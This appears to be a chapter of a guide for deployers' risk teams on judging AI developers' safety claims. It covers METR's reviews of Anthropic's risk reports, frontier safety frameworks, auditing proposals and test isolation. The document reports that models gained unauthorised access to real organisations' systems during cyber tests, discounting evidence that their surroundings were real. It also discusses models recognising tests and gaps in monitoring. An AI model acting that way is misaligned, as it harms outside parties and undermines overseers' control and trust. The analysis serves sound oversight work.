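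Some cards include an outside evaluation, which can be less thorough than it looks. METR, a non-profit that tests the most capable AI models, contributed one to the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 model. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. METR did the work unpaid and wrote the first draft, but Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it. METR disclosed these details, and a risk team should look for them in any outside evaluation.

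Risk reports have less to do with refunds, but they can show how well a developer runs its own controls. Anthropic's 186-page report of August 2026 covers February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the report for security staff, says the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automated filter) that it had previously missed. The gap affected Anthropic's rating for chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other disclosures, including a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. A gap in a weapons filter poses little risk to a retailer, but the retailer could reasonably ask how the developer now checks its other filters.

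### How much the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Most could improve a lot by copying each other, since a company that matched the best commitment among the 12 on each criterion would score 54%.

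Some of the gaps would surprise a bank's compliance staff. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Many companies promised only to "consider" important steps, such as pausing development, or to take them "as appropriate". California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks, which gives developers a reason to keep the wording vague.

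An outside review promised in a framework can also be narrow. The version of Anthropic's policy in force in 2025 called for an outside review about once a year of whether the company had followed its main procedures, but the reviewer would not judge the outcomes. A reviewer could confirm that staff ran the required tests and that the right executive approved the release, without asking whether the tests could have detected a dangerous model. Tillbot's ISO/IEC 42001 certifier likewise checked the company's procedures, not the chatbot's answers.

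The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careful developer with a short policy would do badly. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, which campaigns for better risk management, and three of them had helped write the benchmark they used. The frameworks have changed since then. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a critic's complaint that Anthropic's current policy abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A deployer whose risk assessment cited the old commitments would need to revise it.

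### The claim METR reviewed

On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of one part of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low, up from "very low" in its previous report. A model is misaligned when it acts on aims, or in ways, that its developer didn't intend.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with a chain of eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the abilities they would need to do serious harm unnoticed. Anthropic then argues that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it has missed is very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour in general. It also argues that its safeguards, such as monitoring, would probably prevent a catastrophe if some of these claims were wrong.

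Several layers of protection can make a risk very small, but the calculated risk depends heavily on each estimate. If there is a 1% chance of severe hidden misalignment and the safeguards would stop 70% of the resulting catastrophes, the remaining risk is at most 0.3%. If the figures are 5% and 55%, it is up to 2.25%, more than seven times as high. Anthropic acknowledges that it could be wrong in several ways. For example, its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

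METR describes its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version included material missing from the public one, but it was still Anthropic's account of its own evidence. For an earlier review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had also received answers to its questions. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review but did neither. After Anthropic's feedback, METR made minor wording changes and improved a method, but changed no conclusions.

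### Why METR agreed, and how much that is worth

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Similarly, a company might decide that a new clerk is unlikely to steal £1 million because she can't approve payments above £500. The limit isn't evidence that she is honest, so the company would have to reassess the risk before promoting her.

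Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk, which limits how much a reader can rely on their review. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and a reviewer would conclude "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. A conclusion of "low" should then reduce the reader's estimate only to about 14%. If the reviewer would conclude "low" only 10% of the time when the risk is high, the estimate should fall to less than 3%.

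After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to omit the examples, since details of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But anyone who read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. A deployer that can't see the omitted passages should at least ask whether they would make the conclusion look stronger or weaker.

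Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a detailed reply to the October review. In 2025, the staff who wrote its first report of this kind largely agreed with METR's review, without endorsing every concern, and Anthropic published that review together with an internal one. METR (2026) found that the February report's section on models automating research and development didn't adequately support its conclusion. One fault was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR's criticism apparently led to changes in May 2026, and METR expected the company to revise the public report.

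METR still agreed in May that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model. It has therefore agreed with Anthropic's conclusion at least twice while finding the argument for it inadequate. These judgments are consistent, but a risk team that recorded only "low" would miss most of METR's findings.

METR's reason for agreeing may also not last. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research were also getting harder to measure. If a reviewer accepts a model as safe because it can't do much, that judgement needs an expiry date, as the retailer's acceptance of its chatbot's remaining errors did.

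### What closer access changed

On 15 October, five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access comparable to an employee's. The review was done under the older terms. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

On 5 November, METR published two reviews for which it had seen extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic let METR share its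 main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing but can't judge it for themselves, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

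Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that developers' safety claims are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify cleanly, so investigators should gather new evidence instead of checking off the existing claims. Cotra thinks evaluators should aim to publish as much of their evidence as possible, which would let outside scientists judge the evaluators and make it harder for a developer to get away with choosing a friendly one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) replies in effect that some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

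Each argument holds for some of the evidence. A description of how to defeat a safeguard should stay private, but the number of attempts and failures and the dates could usually be published. A deployer's risk team would also find these details the easiest to use.

### A proposal for auditing developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a standard way to conduct outside reviews of developers whose models are no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would verify the company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would also examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because a test of one released model can miss risks elsewhere.

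The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much confidence an audit can support. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and the researchers recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers. At AAL-2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet technically or organisationally possible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

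METR's October review would probably rank low on this scale because it relied on the company's written account. METR's November reviews were closer to what AAL-2 requires. Unlike a phrase such as "independently reviewed", the labels would help a deployer tell these two kinds of review apart.

Auditors would get access to the model's internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates its computing power, governance records and staff. The company could show the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between auditing and the industry would have to wait before starting the new job. New York's law on hiring software has no such waiting period after an audit. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies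 to shop around for a lenient auditor.

Each report would state the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and any recommendations. The public might see only a summary, while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full text. Auditors would also list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse if any of them stopped being true. If Tillbot's developer replaced its model, for example, it would be immediately clear that the old audit could no longer be cited.

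### Cost, secrecy and a shortage of auditors

Thorough audits will be expensive. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building capacity for this work. A leading developer can spread that cost across a very large number of customers, but a small one can't, so requiring the same audits of both might leave buyers with even fewer companies to choose from.

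Reviewers also have a conflict of interest when the developer pays them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic is paying Accenture while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for an oversight body like the one that inspects the auditors of US public companies. Some of these researchers work for METR, AIUC and other organisations that assess AI, so they would benefit from more auditing.

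Reviewers who work unpaid avoid one source of financial pressure, but they can still face other pressures. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and that its ties would disqualify an accountant. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access may hesitate to embarrass it. METR's published criticism suggests that it hasn't hesitated much so far, though it has not yet rejected Anthropic's overall conclusion in a review.

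Independence is hard to achieve because few people know how to test the most capable models, and many of them have worked for, studied with or befriended the people they would be auditing. Requiring a long wait between working for a developer and auditing it would reduce conflicts of interest, but also the supply of auditors. Until more auditors are trained, it may be more realistic to have several imperfect evaluators assess the same company. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR instead assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as a single evaluator. That helps a deployer choose between suppliers, but all four assessments share whatever blind spots METR has.

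### When a test harms someone outside it

Testing can cause the incidents it is meant to prevent. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. The same outside partner had built all four tests. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products. This is normal for such tests because the safeguards would hide what a model can do.

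Isolation is therefore the first control to check. Before each run, a tester can have the test environment try to reach an outside address, and cancel the run if the connection succeeds. Telling the model to stay inside the test is a much weaker control. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, which is no longer its standard practice. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attacks.

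Nine in 43 is 21%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 36%. That range doesn't apply to a released product with its safeguards on, but a rate in that range is far too high for an uncontrolled test.

The second control is a complete log. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, the company discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident. It had happened in January, about seven months before the affected organisation could learn of it from Anthropic. The outside review was useful even before METR had reached any conclusion, because it required someone to assemble the records.

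Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude reviewed. The review found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. People could not have read 9.2 million transcripts, but a model reviewing them might overlook the same things that a related model overlooked when it acted. Having people or another developer's model review a sample would help show how much the scan missed.

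The third control is a plan for reporting incidents, including who will tell the people affected and who will investigate the cause. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected, but its first explanation was less satisfactory. According to a critic's account reproduced by Mowshowitz, the company blamed the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals" in a letter to Congress, and later backed away from that claim. Amodei accepted that this could have been handled better. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. If a mitigation record listed only the misconfiguration, engineers would fix the network but not the model's behaviour.

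The retailer needs the same controls on a smaller scale. If it red-teams an agent that can pay refunds, it should use invented customers and a copy of the payment system, with passwords that don't work on the real one.

### What a deployer can ask for, and what it must test

A vendor such as Tillbot can reasonably ask its developer which version each published test covers, when the developer last ran it, and what has changed since. It can also ask who paid for an outside review, what the reviewers saw, whether the developer could edit or veto the text, and whether withheld evidence affected the conclusion. It can request prompt notice of incidents and safeguard failures that affect its service. Most of these answers would reveal no trade secrets. A large customer could require these disclosures in its contract, and a smaller one can at least record which questions the developer declined to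 answer.

The developer can't tell the retailer whether the agent states the refund terms correctly or pays the right person, because that depends on Tillbot's software and the retailer's own policies. The retailer has to test both itself, through the finished application, and repeat the tests when the model changes.

The retailer's tests still won't establish whether the agent occasionally does something seriously wrong. Suppose it makes an unauthorised payment in one task out of 10,000. A test of 300 tasks would have only a 3% chance of revealing this, yet an agent that handles 50,000 tasks a month would make about five such payments. A METR review can't rule this out either, since METR was looking for catastrophes. The retailer can, however, set a £100 limit on each payment in the payment system, where the agent can't change it. Five bad payments a month would then cost at most £500, even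 if the developer's safety claims were wrong.
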